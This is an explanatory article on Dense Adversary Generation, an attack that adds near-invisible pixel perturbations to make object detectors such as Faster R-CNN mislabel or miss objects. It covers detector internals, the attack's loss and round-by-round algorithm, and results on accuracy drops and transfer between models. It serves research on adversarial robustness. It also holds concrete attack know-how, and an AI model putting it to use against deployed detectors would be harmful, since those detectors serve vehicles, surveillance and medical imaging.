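# Dense Adversary Generation: how small image perturbations corrupt the labels, boxes and confidence scores of object detectors

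## What an object detector outputs and how an attack can corrupt it

An object detector is a program that tries to find every object of interest in an image. It draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and gives it a class label, such as "car" or "dog", and a confidence score, a number that later steps use to rank and filter the detections. An image classifier instead gives one label to the whole image. Self-driving cars, video surveillance and medical imaging all rely on object detectors.

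Someone who can compute how an image-classifying neural network responds to each pixel can make it give a wrong answer by changing the image too slightly for people to see. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) extended this attack to object detectors with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an algorithm that pushes many candidate regions of an image towards wrong labels at the same time. What such an attack can corrupt depends on how the detector produces its boxes, labels and scores.

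### One image through Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN, the detector that Xie and colleagues attacked, works in two stages. Both use a feature map, which a convolutional neural network called the backbone computes from the image's pixels. The map is a coarse grid in which each cell holds a few hundred numbers describing the part of the image around it. In the version described in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) that uses the VGG-16 backbone, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, so a street photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels produces a grid of roughly 60 by 40 cells.

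A small network, the region proposal network (RPN), then slides over the grid. At each cell it starts from nine reference rectangles called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of a little over 20,000 anchors across the photograph. For each anchor it outputs an objectness score (its estimate of how likely the rectangle is to contain an object of any class) and four numbers that correct the rectangle. Two of the numbers shift the centre by a fraction of the anchor's width and height, and the other two stretch or shrink the rectangle. A horizontal shift of 0.1 moves a 128-pixel-wide anchor about 13 pixels.

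Many corrected anchors cover the same car, so the RPN removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. About 2,000 proposals are left, and in the usual test setting the 300 with the highest objectness go to the next stage.

Ren and colleagues tested how much the detector relies on each of the RPN's two outputs by removing them one at a time, with the second stage held fixed. With 300 proposals, the intact system scored 56.8% on an accuracy measure explained below. It scored 52.1% without the box corrections and 51.4% without the objectness scores, which meant the proposals were chosen at random. Random selection did far more damage with only 100 proposals, lowering the score from 55.1% to 44.6%. So an attacker who scrambles the objectness scores or box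 corrections does some damage even before the detector assigns class labels.

The second stage comes from an earlier detector, described in *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). For each proposal, it takes the matching piece of the feature map and reduces it to a fixed size (7 by 7 cells for VGG-16). It then computes a probability for every class, plus an extra "background" class, and a further correction to the box for each class. A single proposal therefore has a "car" rectangle and a slightly different "bus" rectangle, so the label and the box are not independent outputs. The confidence score is the probability of the class in question.

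Finally, the detector discards detections with confidence scores below a threshold and runs NMS again, this time within each class. A "car" box therefore never suppresses a "bus" box, even if the two coincide.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce three penalties, called losses. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, write the total loss as a plain sum of an objectness loss, a box loss and a class loss.

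- The objectness loss penalises a wrong estimate of whether a candidate region contains anything.
- The class loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.
- The box loss adds up the errors in centre, width and height. A common choice, smooth L1, charges 0.5z² for an error z smaller than 1 and |z| − 0.5 for anything larger, which stops one wild box from dominating the sum.

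In Faster R-CNN, the objectness and box losses train the RPN, and the class and box losses train the second stage. Background regions don't contribute to the box loss because they have no true box to compare the predicted box with.

### Detectors without a proposal stage

One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Its confidence score is the probability that an object is present multiplied by how well the box overlaps it. SSD (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) is closer to an RPN that also predicts classes. It places 8,732 default boxes over a 300 by 300 image and outputs a score per class and four corrections for each box. Both designs normally end with NMS, though Redmon and colleagues found that YOLO gained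 only two to three points from it.

Transformer detectors drop both the anchors and the duplicate removal (NMS). *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduces DETR, in which 100 learned slots ("object queries") each output either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every true object with exactly one slot, so a second box on the same object counts as a mistake and the slots learn not to repeat one another. When Carion and colleagues added NMS after the last layers, accuracy fell slightly because NMS deleted correct boxes. *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses 900 queries that begin as anchor boxes, which the network refines layer by layer. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the YOLO family, lists two recent one-stage members that also work without NMS, YOLOv10 and YOLO26.

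### When a detection counts as correct

All these systems measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the boxes are 40 by 40 pixels, the same 20-pixel error lowers the IoU to 800 / 2,400, or 0.33. Redmon and colleagues noted about YOLO that a small error affects IoU much more for a small box than for a large one.

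A detection counts as correct only if its label is right and its IoU with a true object of that class reaches a threshold, traditionally 0.5. Any other detection is a false alarm, including a second box on an object that already has one. Liu and colleagues sorted SSD's false alarms by cause: poor localisation, confusion with a similar class, confusion with some other class, and confusion with background.

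Average precision (AP) combines these verdicts into one number per class. The evaluator ranks all detections of a class by confidence and goes down the list, computing at each step the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the mean, over evenly spaced recall levels, of the highest precision achieved at that recall or higher.

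A made-up example shows how it behaves. A test set contains four cars, and a detector reports five:

| Confidence | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | wrong, IoU only 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | wrong, background | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP averages the precision at eleven recall levels: 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1. Precision is 1 at the first six levels, 0.75 at the next two, and 0 at the last three, because the detector never finds the fourth car. AP is 7.5 / 11, or about 0.68.

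If an attack changes the label of the top detection from "car" to "bus" and leaves its box alone, the car list loses a correct entry and its AP falls to 0.45. The bus list gains a false alarm with a score of 0.95, probably near the top, so one wrong label can lower the AP of two classes. If the attack instead changes only the score of the badly placed detection, raising it from 0.80 to 0.99, AP falls to 0.55 because an error now ranks first.

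Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. Most of the figures in this field come from two collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, and researchers usually report mAP on it at a threshold of 0.5. COCO has 80 classes, and its main figure is an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The same boxes from one version of DINO score 66.9 on COCO at a threshold of 0.5, 53.8 at 0.75, and 49.4 on the average. Since mAP depends on labels, boxes and ranking, a drop in it doesn't show which of the three an attack has damaged. For that reason, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) introduced separate measures, AP_loc and CSR, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*.

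### Perturbations, budgets and access

An attacker creates an adversarial perturbation by reversing the training procedure, keeping the weights fixed and changing the image to raise the loss, where training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights to lower it. Winter and colleagues describe this as a search for the change δ to an image x, within a budget ε, that makes the loss on x + δ as large as possible. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how a loss depends on each weight, can also calculate how it depends on each pixel. The attacker can choose which loss to raise, or can instead lower the loss for a chosen wrong answer.

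The size of a perturbation can be measured by its L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or by its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. A 1000 by 600 colour photograph consists of 1.8 million values between 0 and 255. Shifting every value by 2, which nobody would notice, gives an L-infinity norm of 2 and an L2 norm of about 2,700. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L-infinity norm of 255 but an L2 norm of only about 440. To interpret a limit on perturbation size, a reader therefore needs to know which norm it uses and whether pixel values run to 255 or, as in many papers, to 1. In the example that opens the DAG paper, no colour value changes by as much as 10 out of 255, yet Faster R-CNN's detections are completely wrong.

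Attacks also differ in what the attacker has to know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the results. One workaround is to compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the model under attack. Winter and colleagues also recognise an intermediate grey-box case, where the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights. White-box results are best read as a worst case, since few people outside a company will have its detector's weights.

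### Four ways to fail

A detector under attack can miss an object, give it the wrong label, invent an object, or put the box in the wrong place. Chow and colleagues call the first three vanishing, mislabelling and fabrication. *ODPure* (2026), which deals with backdoors (triggers planted in a model during training), uses nearly the same three categories. Misplaced boxes get less attention. Winter and colleagues put them under "other outputs", along with ShiftAttack, an attack that only moves the boxes.

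The four failures have different causes inside the pipeline. An object goes missing when every box on it scores below the threshold or is classified as "background", or when the RPN never proposes the region. An object gets the wrong label when an incorrect object class becomes the most probable. The detector invents an object when it scores a patch of background above the threshold. A box is misplaced when the corrections applied to it are wrong.

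Average precision also penalizes these failures differently. A missing object lowers recall. A wrong label lowers recall for the true class and precision for the predicted one. A misplaced box has no effect while its IoU stays above the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the score unchanged. Below the threshold, the box counts as both a missed object and a false alarm. One perturbation often causes several kinds of failure in the same image, and Winter and colleagues use the category "random output" for attacks that don't target a particular kind.

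Detectors are usually considered harder to attack than classifiers, although they can fail in more ways. *ODPure* points out that predicting both class and location widens the attack surface, and an attacker who wants a single pedestrian to disappear can ignore the rest of the picture. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) gives the standard reason for the difficulty, that detectors predict locations, categories and confidence jointly. The number of candidate detections is a more concrete obstacle.

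To fool a classifier, an attacker has to change one answer. A rectangle, however, has two opposite corners, and each can fall on almost any pixel, so the number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels. For the 1000 by 600 photograph that is about 90 billion. Faster R-CNN looks at only some 20,000 of them, but even so dozens may cover the same car. Suppose the attack spoils the best one. NMS would have deleted the runners-up as duplicates; with the best box gone, the next takes its place and the car is still there. The attack has to bring down all of them, with one set of pixel changes, while the budget stays the same. (It does get some help from the shared feature map, since a change to one cell reaches every proposal that overlaps it.)

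Perturbing the image can also change the proposals, because the RPN generates them from that image. Xie and colleagues found that the detector may still classify the new proposals correctly even when the perturbation fools it on all the old ones. DAG therefore attacks a much denser set of proposals than the detector normally keeps.

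## How Dense Adversary Generation computes its perturbation

Faster R-CNN classifies each proposal separately, so an attacker can treat one photograph as hundreds or thousands of small classification problems that share the same pixels. Xie and colleagues built DAG on this observation. They call anything in the image that needs a label a "target". An image classifier has one target, the whole image. A semantic segmentation network, which labels every pixel, has one target per pixel, and a detector has one per proposal. DAG works the same way in all three cases, and they ran it on segmentation networks as well as detectors.

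The attacker needs a true label for every target, as well as the model's weights. Xie and colleagues took the labels from the PASCAL VOC annotations. Someone attacking a photograph without annotations would have to label the objects by hand or treat the detector's output on the clean image as correct.

### A wrong label for every target

Before it changes any pixel, DAG chooses a wrong label to push each target towards. PASCAL VOC has 21 classes, including background. For each image, DAG draws a random permutation of these classes that maps no class to itself. If the permutation maps "dog" to "train", every target in the image that is really a dog gets the wrong label "train".

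DAG could instead draw a separate wrong label for each proposal, but the permutation probably makes the attack easier because it gives every proposal for the same object the same wrong label. Dozens of proposals may cover one dog, and if one were pushed towards "train" and its neighbour towards "cow", the pixel changes that help with one might hinder the other.

Because background is among the 21 classes, exactly one object class in each image has "background" as its wrong label. If that class is "person", DAG tries to make the detector miss the people in that image and mislabel everything else.

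### The loss

For each target, the second stage of Faster R-CNN computes one raw score per class. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. DAG works with the raw scores. Define the gap of target n on image X as

gₙ(X) = (raw score of the true class) − (raw score of the chosen wrong class).

A positive gap means that the true class is ahead of the wrong one. The DAG loss is the sum of the gaps over all N targets:

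L(X) = g₁(X) + g₂(X) + … + g_N(X).

The attack changes the image to make L smaller, which lowers the scores of the true classes and raises those of the wrong ones.

Raw scores have an advantage over probabilities when the detector is very confident. With only two classes and a gap of 7 between their raw scores, the true class has a probability of 0.999, and the slope of that probability with respect to the gap, p(1 − p), is about 0.0009. At a gap of 0 the slope is 0.25, about 270 times as large. An attack on probabilities would therefore get almost no gradient from the most confident proposals, which are the ones it most needs to change. The slope of the raw gap doesn't shrink in this way.

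In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review that restates DAG in its own notation, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker could use probabilities instead of raw scores. They add that attacks on raw scores tend to succeed much more often in some settings, such as against networks trained with defensive distillation, an early defence.

### One round of the attack

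In each round, DAG works only on the targets that the detector still gets right. If it minimised L directly, it could reduce the sum by further lowering the gap for a target that already has the wrong label, while another target stayed correct. Each round has four steps.

1. Compute the class scores of every target on the current image. The targets whose highest-scoring class is still the true one form the active target set.
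2. For each active target, compute the gradient of the wrong-class score minus the gradient of the true-class score, with respect to every pixel value. Add these gradients together to get one array, r, the size of the image.
3. Multiply r by 0.5 / max|r|, where max|r| is its largest entry, ignoring signs. The largest change to any pixel value is now exactly 0.5 grey levels, on the scale from 0 to 255.
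4. Add the scaled array to the image and to a running total, which will be the final perturbation.

Step 3 changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient. A value with a tenth of the largest gradient moves by 0.05 grey levels. Many other attacks, including Chow and colleagues' TOG family, use only the sign of the gradient, so they move every value by the same amount in each round, however little it affects the outcome. The scaling in step 3 also means that the overall size of the loss doesn't affect the size of the step. Targets with large gradients have the most influence on the step's direction.

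The active set can grow as well as shrink because step 1 rechecks every target, not just those from the previous round. If a change aimed at one proposal restores the correct label of another, the second proposal goes back into the sum.

DAG removes a target from the active set as soon as any wrong class has the highest score, even if it isn't the class that DAG chose. The final label can therefore differ from the one the permutation assigned. For example, the detector may label a car "bus" while DAG is pushing it towards "sheep". DAG then stops working on that target, and the label can remain "bus".

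The attack ends when the active set is empty or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds, 150 for detection and 200 for segmentation. (In the published pseudocode, the test for an empty set comes before the line that recomputes the set. Someone who copies it literally can end up with a round that has no active targets, a summed gradient of zero and a division by zero in step 3. The test should come straight after step 1.)

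Most images need far fewer rounds than the maximum. Xie and colleagues report an average of 47 rounds for Faster R-CNN with ZFNet, a small backbone, and 41 with VGG-16. On fewer than 1% of images, the network still classified some targets correctly after the maximum number of rounds, but they describe the perturbations DAG produced even in these cases as reasonable.

They also say that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks, arguably because there are many more possible boxes than pixels. Their averages only partly support this. Segmentation took 32 rounds with AlexNet, another small backbone, but 54 with VGG-16, which is more than the VGG-16 detector needed.

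Networks of this kind usually receive an image from which the software has subtracted an average image. After the last round, the attacker therefore adds the average back, then raises any pixel value below 0 to 0 and lowers any above 255 to 255. This can remove part of the perturbation and could in principle weaken the attack, but Xie and colleagues saw little effect, mainly because the perturbations are so small.

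### Two pixels and two targets

An example with two pixels, two classes and two targets shows how the perturbation builds up over the rounds. On the clean image, the true score exceeds the wrong score by 1.0 for target 1 and 3.0 for target 2, so both have the right label. The gradient of the wrong score minus the true score is (1, 0.5) for target 1 and (0.5, −1) for target 2. Raising the first pixel by one grey level therefore narrows the gap by 1 for target 1 and by 0.5 for target 2. Raising the second pixel by one grey level narrows the gap by 0.5 for target 1 but widens it by 1 for target 2.

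In round 1 both targets are active, and their gradients add up to (1.5, −0.5). The largest entry is 1.5, so DAG multiplies the sum by 0.5 / 1.5 and gets a step of (0.5, −0.17). The gap of target 1 falls by 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.17, or 0.42. The gap of target 2 falls by 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17, which is also 0.42.

| Round | Active targets | Step | Gap of target 1 | Gap of target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
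| start | – | – | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | (0.50, −0.17) | 0.58 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | (0.50, −0.17) | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | (0.50, −0.17) | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2 | (0.25, −0.50) | −0.25 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 2 | (0.25, −0.50) | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | (0.25, −0.50) | −0.25 | −0.13 |

Target 1 flips after round 3 and drops out of the sum. From round 4 on, DAG follows the gradient of target 2 alone, so the second pixel changes the most. Target 2 flips after round 6, and the attack stops because the active set is empty. The total perturbation is (2.25, −2.0).

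Without the active set, DAG would have repeated the step from round 1. Target 2 would have flipped only after round 8, with a total perturbation of (4.0, −1.33). Most of the extra change would have pushed target 1 further past a boundary it had already crossed, down to a gap of −2.33. In this case, dropping the fooled target saves two rounds and cuts the largest pixel change from 4.0 to 2.25.

The example is an easy case because the two gradients are at right angles, so the later steps don't change the gap of target 1. If the gradient of target 2 were (0, −1) instead, target 1 would still flip after round 3, with a gap of −0.13. But in round 4 DAG would lower the second pixel by 0.5 to attack target 2, which would raise the gap of target 1 to 0.13. The detector would then label target 1 correctly again, and target 1 would rejoin the active set in round 5. With hundreds of targets on one image,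 some are likely to switch back and forth like this.

A real network's gradients also change as the image changes, so DAG has to recompute them in every round.

### Which proposals become targets

DAG targets every pixel in segmentation, but its targets in detection are proposals, which depend on the image that DAG is changing. It takes these proposals from the clean image and keeps them fixed throughout the attack, so its stopping rule doesn't cover the new proposals that the RPN produces from the finished adversarial image.

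Xie and colleagues' remedy is to attack so many rectangles that any new proposal will probably lie close to one of them. They did this by raising one setting, the NMS threshold in the RPN, from 0.70 to 0.90. NMS deletes a proposal when its IoU with a higher-scoring one is above the threshold, so at 0.90 it deletes only near-copies, and the average number of proposals per image rises from about 300 to about 3,000. The attacker makes this change in a private copy of the detector while computing the perturbation.

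Raising the NMS threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 keeps more overlapping proposals. If two boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted sideways by d pixels, their IoU is (100 − d) / (100 + d), which equals 0.70 when d is about 18 and 0.90 when d is about 5. So at the usual threshold, NMS can remove such boxes within about 18 pixels of a strong proposal, while at the higher threshold it removes only those within about 5 pixels.

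In VGG-16, feature-map cells are 16 pixels apart. A rectangle shifted 5 pixels from an attacked one uses almost the same cells, so the second stage tends to give it almost the same class scores. If the shift is 18 pixels, the rectangle has moved by more than a whole cell, and the error is less likely to carry over.

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of density by varying the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 on Faster R-CNN with the ZFNet backbone. The detector's mAP on the attacked images fell as the threshold rose. This is good evidence that density matters, although it doesn't show how often a new proposal escapes on a given image. Density also slows the attack, since DAG needs more rounds when there are more targets. Chow and colleagues timed DAG at about 8 seconds per image, compared with 0.14 seconds for the detector to process a clean one.

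Not all of the 3,000 proposals become targets. DAG keeps a proposal only if it passes two tests:

- Its IoU with the closest true object is above 0.1.
- The detector's confidence score for that object's class is above 0.1.

If a proposal passes both tests for several objects, it gets the label of the object it overlaps most.

Both limits are loose. A 100-pixel box shifted sideways by 80 pixels still has an IoU of 0.11 with its original position. Such a box would not count as a correct detection, but the second stage also corrects boxes and might move it onto the object, so it makes sense to attack it. The confidence limit also lets in some proposals that the detector already gets wrong. A proposal that scores 0.15 for "dog" and 0.80 for "background" is a target, but it starts outside the active set, and DAG acts on it only if the perturbation happens to make "dog" the top class.

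Wiyatno and colleagues reverse the tie-break, writing that if several proposals on the same object pass both tests, DAG keeps only the one with the highest IoU. That would leave one target per object and defeat the purpose of making the proposals dense. In the original paper, the tie-break applies when one proposal matches several objects, and anyone reimplementing DAG should follow that version.

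Xie and colleagues excluded targets whose true label is "background" to keep the implementation simple, so the loss includes no term for making the detector report an object where there is none, such as on an empty stretch of road. Any such detection is a side effect. This limit comes from the choice of targets, not from the method. In segmentation, they used DAG to make a "fooling image", in which a person sees nothing recognizable but the network finds objects.

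Chow and colleagues concluded that DAG can directly attack only two-stage detectors, because it has to manipulate the RPN. This is true of DAG as published, but the loss itself needs only a list of regions with class scores, which a one-stage detector also has. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) ran DAG on the standard SSD, a one-stage detector, and on their own version designed to resist attack. SSD may even be the simpler case. Its default boxes are in the same places whatever the image shows, so the boxes DAG attacks are the ones the detector will classify in the finished image.

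### No box term and no fixed budget

The DAG loss contains only class scores, not box corrections or objectness scores, so moving a box does not in itself change the loss. Boxes may still move, because every output depends on the same altered feature map, but DAG does not optimize for this or check whether it happens. Other attacks add a term for the box to their loss.

The loss also has no penalty for the size of the perturbation. The algorithm limits the change in each round to 0.5 grey levels but sets no limit on the total, so over 150 rounds a pixel value could in principle move by 75 grey levels, which would be clearly visible.

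Real perturbations are far smaller than this ceiling. Chow and colleagues measured a largest change of about 6 grey levels. One reason is that DAG usually stops early. It runs for an average of 41 to 47 rounds, which lowers the ceiling to between 21 and 24 grey levels. A pixel value would reach even that only if it had the largest gradient in every round, always with the same sign. In the toy case, six rounds would have allowed a change of 3.0, and the larger of the two changes was 2.25.

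DAG tries to flip every target and changes the image as much as that takes, whereas a budgeted attack looks for the most damage within a fixed limit. An image whose targets are harder to flip gets more rounds. This is convenient for an attacker, but it makes attacks harder for researchers to compare, since a lower mAP may only mean that one attack changed the image more. A fair comparison has to report the size of the perturbation alongside the accuracy.

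DAG sets no fixed limit on the total size of its perturbation, but some later work adds one. Lébé and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds on PASCAL VOC with an L2 limit of 3.0, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For their 300 by 300 images, that is a typical change of about 1.5 grey levels per value. They chose the number of rounds so that the attack would reach the limit on every model, so their version tests how much damage a given amount of change can do. The original attack instead stops as soon as no target is classified correctly.

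A comparison table in *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), a paper about attacks on transformer detectors, lists DAG with 50 rounds and a budget of 0.063, or 16 grey levels, figures taken from an earlier paper. That budget is more than twice the largest change that Chow and colleagues measured, so it would rarely have constrained DAG as Xie and colleagues designed it.

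### How other papers restate the algorithm

The name DAG doesn't always refer to the same calculation. In Chow and colleagues' version, the attack lowers the sum of z × (p − p′) over proposals. Here p is the probability of the correct class, p′ is the probability of a randomly chosen wrong class, and z is 1 for a foreground proposal (one that covers an object) and 0 for background. The step still scales the gradient by its largest entry, as in the original, but several other things have changed.

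| | Xie and colleagues | Chow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the loss | raw, before softmax | probabilities |
| Targets in the sum | those the detector still gets right | all foreground proposals |
| Source of the proposals | the clean image | the current, partly perturbed image |
| Wrong labels | one permutation of classes per image | a random label per proposal |

Using the foreground mask alone would bring back the waste in the eight-round version of the toy case, because proposals that DAG has already fooled would stay in the sum. Using probabilities partly makes up for this, because once a target is firmly in the wrong class, the slope of its probabilities is close to zero and it adds little to the gradient. But the slope is also close to zero for targets firmly in the right class, so the attack may start slowly on them. Taking proposals from the current image would directly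 address the problem of new proposals, but the set of targets would then change from round to round.

Chow and colleagues also call their formula equivalent to using gradients of the class loss, −log p. This is right in that only class predictions matter, but the class loss weights targets differently from DAG. With two classes, the gradient of −log p for one target is (1 − p) times the gradient of (wrong score − true score), so it points in the same direction as DAG's gradient for that target. In a sum over many targets, however, a target with p = 0.999 would have a thousandth of the weight it has in DAG, and the combined direction could be quite different.

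The papers also disagree on what kind of attack DAG is. Chow and colleagues call it an "untargeted random attack", while Wiyatno and colleagues call it targeted, by which they mean that the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. The loss is targeted because it uses a specific wrong class for every proposal, but the stopping rule is untargeted because any wrong class satisfies it. An attacker who needs the detector to label every stop sign as an umbrella would have to change step 1 so that a target stays active until the chosen class has the highest score.

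## How far DAG lowers accuracy, and on which detectors

Xie and colleagues tested DAG on four Faster R-CNN models, two with the small ZFNet backbone and two with the larger VGG-16. In each pair, one model was trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 training images and the other on the 2007 and 2012 images together. For each model, DAG computed a separate perturbation for each of the 4,952 images in the VOC 2007 test set.

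| Backbone | Training images | Clean mAP | mAP after DAG | mAP after shuffled DAG | Typical change per colour value, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 | 0.35 |
| ZFNet | 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 | 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 | 0.22 |
| VGG-16 | 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 | 0.25 |

(The paper's text gives the last clean score as 72.04, but both of its tables have 72.07. The last column converts its root-mean-square measure of perturbation size into grey levels.)

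Every model loses more than 90% of its score, and the remainder may come from only a handful of correct detections. When precision is averaged over eleven recall levels, a class whose top-ranked detection is correct scores at least 1/11, or about 9 points, even if the detector misses every other object of that class.

VGG-16 was the more accurate backbone but was easier to fool than ZFNet. When both models were trained on 2007 images, DAG needed fewer rounds for VGG-16 and changed the image less.

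Xie and colleagues observe that models with more training data are often more sensitive to the attack. In both pairs, the extra training images raised the score on clean images and lowered it on attacked ones. But DAG sets no fixed limit on perturbation size, and it changed the images about an eighth more for the models with more training data. Only a test at equal perturbation size could show whether those models are more sensitive.

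The typical changes are so small that saving the image could erase them. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole grey levels, so any change below half a level rounds to zero. With a root mean square of 0.22, at most a fifth of the values can have changed by half a level or more. An attacker who has to deliver the image as a file might therefore lose much of the perturbation, although the largest changes would survive.

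### The shuffled control

Xie and colleagues tested whether the size of the perturbation was enough to explain the drop in accuracy. They randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which leaves its L-infinity and L2 norms unchanged, then added the result to the image and averaged the scores over three shuffles. The shuffled perturbations lowered mAP by less than half a point on every model.

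This rules out the perturbation's size as the cause. Xie and colleagues correctly conclude that its spatial structure lowers accuracy, but shuffling changes that structure in two ways. It breaks the match between the perturbation and the objects in the image, and it makes the perturbation's texture more like random noise. Adding one image's perturbation to a different image would have broken the match but kept the texture.

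### From one Faster R-CNN to another

The scores so far are for white-box attacks. To see what an attacker could do without the model's weights, Xie and colleagues tested each model on the images perturbed to attack the others. They also tried R-FCN, another two-stage detector, with the deeper backbones ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Each row of the table is a source of perturbations and each column is a model under attack. "07" and "07+12" are the years of the training images.

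| Perturbation from | ZFNet 07 | ZFNet 07+12 | VGG-16 07 | VGG-16 07+12 | R-FCN ResNet-50 | R-FCN ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 76.40 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet 07 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 74.01 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet 07+12 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 72.29 | 74.68 |
| VGG-16 07 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 72.84 | 74.79 |
| VGG-16 07+12 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 70.55 | 72.78 |
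| sum of both 07+12 models | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 63.93 | 67.25 |

(For the attack from ZFNet 07 on VGG-16 07+12, the text has 69.74, with two digits swapped.)

Perturbations transferred well between models that differ only in their training images, though less well for VGG-16 than for ZFNet. Those from ZFNet 07 lowered the other ZFNet model's accuracy from 61.07 to 22.15, about two thirds of the drop from a direct attack. The VGG-16 model trained on both years fell from 72.07 to 48.05 under perturbations from the other VGG-16 model, about a third of the drop from a direct attack. Denser proposals strengthened both the direct attack and the transfer between the two ZFNet models.

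Both models in each pair were trained on the 2007 images, which could explain part of the transfer. Xie and colleagues therefore trained a ZFNet model on only the 2012 validation images. Perturbations from ZFNet 07 lowered this model's score from 56.03 to 25.40, and perturbations from this model lowered ZFNet 07's score from 58.70 to 30.41. Each model lost roughly half its accuracy even though the two had no training images in common.

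DAG's perturbations barely transfer between different backbones. The ZFNet 07 perturbations that nearly disabled the model they were generated on lower the accuracy of the VGG-16 models by about three points and that of R-FCN with ResNet-101 by about two.

Perturbations seem to transfer better between networks that share a backbone than between networks that share a task. On a set of 687 images, perturbations computed on a segmentation network with a VGG-16 backbone lowered the VGG-16 detector's score from 68.88 to 56.33, while those from the ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63. Perturbations from the VGG-16 detector also lowered the segmentation network's score, from 54.87 to 43.06.

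One likely reason is that training usually starts from a backbone that has learned to classify images. Two VGG-16 networks may start from the same weights and still have similar features after learning different tasks. If so, an attacker who knows which public backbone a company used already has a useful part of the model.

### Adding perturbations together

Since a perturbation made on one backbone barely affects another, an attacker can add several together without their getting in each other's way. Xie and colleagues write this as an approximation. If r_A is a perturbation computed on network A, and f_B gives the class scores of network B, then

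f_B(X + r_A) ≈ f_B(X), and so f_B(X + r_A + r_B) ≈ f_B(X + r_B).

Networks A and B each respond to the sum of their perturbations almost as they would to their own perturbation alone. The sum of the two 07+12 perturbations lowers the ZFNet model's accuracy to 2.13 and the VGG-16 model's to 4.28, nearly as low as the direct attacks do.

The sum of the ZFNet and VGG-16 perturbations also lowers accuracy more than either one alone on networks that were not used to generate them. The ZFNet perturbation lowers the accuracy of R-FCN with ResNet-101 by 3.4 points, the VGG-16 perturbation by 5.3, and their sum by 10.8. When the sum is shuffled, the drop is less than half a point.

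R-FCN's accuracy fell most when Xie and colleagues added four perturbations, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks. The ResNet-101 version's score dropped from 80.20 to 64.52. The test set had only 110 images because they had to leave out images used to train R-FCN. Some of the 20 classes probably had only a few objects, so the exact figure is uncertain. The perturbation from the AlexNet segmentation network added little, since the other three alone lowered the score to 65.23.

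The sum of four perturbations is also larger than the individual ones, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in root mean square. The shuffled control shows that size alone has little effect, but it doesn't show how well a single perturbation would transfer if the attacker enlarged it to match the sum. So the gain may come partly from combining different networks and partly from having a larger perturbation in a useful direction.

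Even 64.52 is far above the near-zero scores of a direct attack. A detector that loses a fifth of its accuracy still finds most objects.

### Other detectors and other image sizes

Chow and colleagues repeated the direct attack in 2020 with their own version of DAG. It lowered the accuracy of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN from 67.37 to 3.56, so the main result doesn't depend on the original code or the exact form of the loss. The attacked images scored 0.999 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

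The same images had little effect on one-stage detectors. YOLOv3 fell from 83.43 to 81.21 with its standard backbone and from 71.84 to 70.37 with a smaller one. SSD fell from 76.11 to 75.15 in its 300-pixel version and from 79.83 to 78.38 in its 512-pixel version.

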